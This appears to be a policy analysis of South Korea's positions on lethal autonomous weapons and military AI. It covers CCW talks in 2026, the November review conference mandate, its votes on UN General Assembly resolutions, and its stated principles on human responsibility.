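South Korea spoke twice in the preparatory committee. On the first day, its ambassador called the elements "a remarkable milestone" and the expert group the most appropriate forum, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day, speaking about future work, its delegation said it wanted "all major states" in the process and warned that splitting the effort between forums would weaken it. It argued that since the parties had agreed on one report despite their differences, they could also agree on how to continue within the CCW.

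Neither statement addressed the definition, the degree of human control or the legal form of an instrument. South Korea spoke of "future discussions". The Philippines, speaking directly after it on the first day, called a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument "the necessary next step", and Sri Lanka wanted the same mandate with a deadline. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Japan hoped to work towards rules that could gain consensus. South Korea's position was closest to those of these two allies, though it was less specific than either about future work.

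South Korea preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, but the two countries had different aims. Russia saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions or restrictions and wanted to limit what civil society groups could say in meetings. South Korea supported the full participation of all observers and condemned Russia's war against Ukraine in both its national papers.

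### The November mandate

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year.

The proposal was weakened over the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, then a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposed text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly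 objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither phrase was in the text.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which let the group formulate only elements of an instrument, but it does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Making it a binding protocol would require another decision at a later CCW meeting, where any party could block it.

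Løvold does not report which side South Korea took. In September it had asked for a "mutually acceptable outcome", a phrase that fits the November text but would also have fit a mandate to negotiate a treaty if Russia had been willing to accept one.

### Whether to stay in a consensus forum

The argument for the CCW depends on which states take part in it. Japan's delegation holds that rules on these weapons will be effective only if the major powers, including those with advanced technology, help to make them. Ukraine, where both sides in the war depend heavily on drones, told the expert group that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it. South Africa wanted negotiations to begin but cautioned against moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Supporters can also note that in September the United States, Russia, China and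 India all accepted the same report.

Treaties that leave out a likely enemy can be fragile. Al-Monitor noted that several European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. South Korea has reason to take that example seriously because of North Korea. Even a protocol that every major power joined would not bind the North, which may be one reason Seoul has put its name to draft articles that create no obligations.

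The case against the forum is that one government can block an agreement. Panama told the preparatory committee that some parties were using consensus "as a power of a veto" and proposed cutting the group's meetings to at most five days a year if the new mandate only repeated the old one. As long as Russia sees no need for new restrictions and Turkey rejects a binding instrument, more meeting time won't produce a treaty by consensus. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere.

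South Korea's papers support part of this criticism. In 2025 it regretted that a "political impasse" had kept the parties' annual meetings from doing their work, and that the latest had been shortened to a single day. It hoped the review conference would restore the meetings, but it has never blamed the consensus rule for these problems.

Palestine proposed that the parties convene a special conference on autonomous weapons under Article 8 of the convention if the review conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate. This possible middle course would keep the work inside the CCW, as South Korea wants, but whether a state could still veto the outcome would depend on how the special conference made decisions.

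The consensus rule also protects South Korea, which could block a protocol that threatened its border defences, even without help from the United States or Russia. In the General Assembly, a majority could outvote South Korea.

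## South Korea and the General Assembly's resolutions

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023 and has adopted three resolutions on the subject so far.

| Adopted | Resolution | Main request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 78/241 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General | 152 |
| 2 December 2024 | 79/62 | Consultations in New York in 2025 | 166 |
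| 1 December 2025 | 80/57 | Completion of the Geneva group's set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 |

According to Canada's reply, the first resolution invited views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems that autonomous weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. The resolution also put the subject on the next year's agenda, a step Stop Killer Robots (2023) considered critical because it gave states another forum in which to act. Russia told the First Committee that it would vote against the draft, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

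The committee approved the second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) reports that the votes in favour rose to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs. Small changes between votes can therefore reflect which states were present. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

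In October 2026 a fourth resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no record of a vote in the full Assembly, which voted as late as 22 December in earlier years.

These totals don't show how South Korea voted. Its vote in 2025 is clear, but its votes in 2023, 2024 and 2026 remain unconfirmed. Its allies' votes are a poor guide to them, because those allies split in 2025.

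### What a yes vote means

A yes vote gives a resolution political support but creates no legal duty. Some paragraphs still have a direct effect because the Assembly controls its own work. For example, paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text of resolution 80/57, put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. Paragraph 3, on the set of elements, is only a request to the CCW parties.

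Delegations can also ask for separate votes on paragraphs, which lets a government support a resolution without supporting every part of it. The United States, Iran and Russia asked for such votes on the 2025 draft, and the committee voted on eleven paragraphs before approving the whole draft.

A government can further limit what its vote implies by giving an explanation of vote or position, a short speech on how it understands the text. The speech does not change the resolution or the vote count, but it makes it harder for others to cite the vote later as agreement on a point on which the government had reserved its position. India (2025) voted for the resolution and then explained that it still considered the CCW the appropriate forum, so others could not fairly count its vote as support for moving the talks elsewhere.

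### South Korea's votes in 2025

The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each country's votes on 6 November 2025. South Korea voted for the resolution as a whole and for nine of the eleven paragraphs, and abstained on the other two. It did not co-sponsor the resolution.

The table compares South Korea with three other sponsors of the draft articles it had backed in Geneva. The table omits five paragraphs of the preamble, all of which South Korea supported.

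| Text | Total | South Korea | United Kingdom | Poland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 8: military AI and autonomous weapons as complementary subjects | 140-2-8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preamble 10: the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations | 135-3-14 | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Preamble 12: his report and the New York consultations | 137-1-15 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No |
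| Paragraph 1: a comprehensive approach and further exchanges | 142-0-10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph 3: completing the elements with a view to negotiations | 135-5-13 | Abstained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paragraph 4: the subject's place on the 2026 agenda | 140-4-8 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Resolution as a whole | 156-5-8 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No |

Both abstentions concern negotiations. The tenth paragraph of the preamble notes the Secretary-General's calls for states to start negotiating a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It also notes his remark that the CCW's work is moving in the right direction, which South Korea could presumably accept. South Korea abstained even though noting a call does not mean endorsing it.

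Paragraph 3 is more revealing because most of it matches South Korea's stated policy. In it, the Assembly asks the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements, and in its working paper later that month South Korea urged the parties to "redouble our efforts to build consensus" on those elements. South Korea probably could not support the closing phrase about future negotiations. It may also have objected to the Assembly telling the Geneva group where its work should lead, since the group's mandate left the nature of any instrument open. The vote is consistent with either explanation.

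Abstaining was a mild way to register this, since South Korea could have voted against the paragraph, as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and Argentina did. Japan voted the same way as South Korea in all twelve votes. Australia, Canada and Estonia, which had also sponsored the draft articles, supported both of the disputed paragraphs, so the articles' sponsors did not all take the same position on negotiations. North Korea also abstained on both paragraphs, but it voted against the resolution as a whole.

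### The joint explanation of 2025

South Korea's working paper does not name the governments that joined the explanation of vote it cites, or describe their reservations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists only one explanation of vote by a group of states on the autonomous weapons resolution, delivered by the United Kingdom. South Korea probably meant this one, but the list does not name the group's other members or describe their reservations either.

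The United Kingdom voted for both paragraphs on which South Korea abstained. If the two governments did make a joint statement, it may not explain South Korea's abstentions, because the states behind it had voted differently on negotiations.

### The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations

South Korea and other governments answered the Secretary-General's request for views under the 2023 resolution. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) combines elements of the replies in a summary "without prejudice to their individual positions", so a point cannot be attributed to South Korea just because it appears there. The replies differed on substance, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 12 submissions that referred to the need to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

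The consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025 were open to states outside the CCW. South Korea joined a statement by 21 governments, which an Australian diplomat delivered on the first day. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) names the members: 17 European states, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. All ten sponsors of the draft articles except the United States took part.

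South Korea also made its own statement that day. *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) lists both that statement and the joint one in the discussion after in den Bosch's briefing on the Geneva talks. It does not list South Korea as a speaker in the later sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics. South Korea's choice of session fits the hope it expressed in 2024 that the New York meeting would help the expert group with its mandate.

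Many other governments were also absent from the later sessions. Russia complained afterwards that a limited number of states had used the consultations to repeat well-known positions. The speakers' list gives the complaint some support, since Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Costa Rica and El Salvador spoke repeatedly.

### The separate resolution on military AI

South Korea was cautious about the resolutions on autonomous weapons but took the lead on military AI in general. In September 2024 it co-hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Sixty-three states supported the summit's *Blueprint for Action*. That autumn South Korea and the Netherlands proposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

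In *Cluster 5 (Other Disarmament Measures & International Security)*, the speech presenting the draft, the Republic of Korea said the resolution would "build on and complement ongoing multilateral processes". The resolution asked states for their views on the opportunities and risks of military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Governments could therefore discuss intelligence analysis, logistics or command systems in New York without reopening the Geneva group's work.

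In 2025 the two governments proposed a follow-up resolution for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Kim (2025) introduced it for South Korea in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*, and the First Committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate described a gradual approach that respected countries' different paces and did not assume a fixed endpoint.

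### Human responsibility in South Korea's submission

South Korea's 2025 submission under resolution 79/239 is more specific about people's role than the country's national papers in Geneva. In it, South Korea says that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". It also says the people concerned should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. It wants "appropriate human involvement" throughout development, deployment and use, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force.

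South Korea supports these safeguards because some AI systems are opaque, biased data or poor design can produce unintended results, and poorly trained staff may rely too readily on a machine's output. It thinks such failures could lead to miscalculation or unintended escalation. It is firmer on nuclear weapons, calling it crucial to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use. That would cover both software that gives a leader information and software that carries out an order.

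The word "appropriate" leaves much unspecified. South Korea does not say how long an officer must have to review a recommendation, or what should happen when a commander can't trace how the system produced it. A government could accept every principle in the submission and still let an officer approve dozens of targets an hour.

South Korea also argues in the submission that AI could improve surveillance and decision support, which could help armies tell combatants from civilians, estimate incidental damage and take precautions, and that AI could help to monitor ceasefires. It is testing some of this technology at its peacekeeping camp in South Sudan. It warns that overly restrictive rules could stifle innovation, and considers it "premature" to create legally binding instruments without a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is.

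South Korea expressly excluded autonomous weapons from the submission, so its judgment that binding rules are premature applies only to other military AI and is not a rejection of a treaty on autonomous weapons. South Korea's abstentions in November 2025 are better evidence of its caution about such a treaty.

### One problem in two forums

Keeping the subjects apart has practical advantages. Most military AI is not a weapon, and a convention on conventional weapons is an awkward place to discuss supply planning or ceasefire monitoring. The Assembly also includes states that have not joined the CCW. The separation also leaves autonomous weapons in South Korea's preferred forum while the country shapes the wider debate as a main sponsor.

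Taking no position on a treaty has also helped the military AI resolution attract votes. Austria, Brazil and the Philippines, all main sponsors of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, co-sponsored it. So did Turkey, which abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution and has rejected a binding instrument in Geneva. These four states would hardly have agreed on a text that took a position on a treaty.

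Belarus and Russia object to the additional forum. Belarus told the First Committee that the draft on military AI lacked clear definitions and that states should use existing bodies, including the CCW expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission. Russia questioned the value of separate exchanges in Geneva when the commission could hold a similar discussion at no extra cost. Russia called the expert group the optimal platform for discussing autonomous weapons and key issues of military AI, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), another machine transcript. Russia also benefits from the group's consensus rule.

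The objection is stronger when applied to the technology. Suppose a program picks out buildings as targets and an officer approves each strike. The program is decision support, a subject for the military AI discussions. If an army installs the same program in a drone that attacks without waiting for approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon and a subject for the CCW. The program may make the same mistakes in both cases, and nominal human control adds little protection. If states adopted strict rules on the drone in Geneva but only general principles on the program in New York, an army could avoid the strict rules by having an officer approve each strike.

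South Korea's own conduct is open to a version of this criticism. It helped open a separate discussion on closely related technology, then warned in Geneva two years later, in September 2026, that splitting the work on autonomous weapons between forums would weaken it. In the 2025 submission, South Korea describes the UN discussions, the REAIM summits and the expert group as "mutually reinforcing and complementary". That is plausible if each forum takes account of what the others decide about human control, but neither the submission nor resolution 80/57 provides a way to ensure that.
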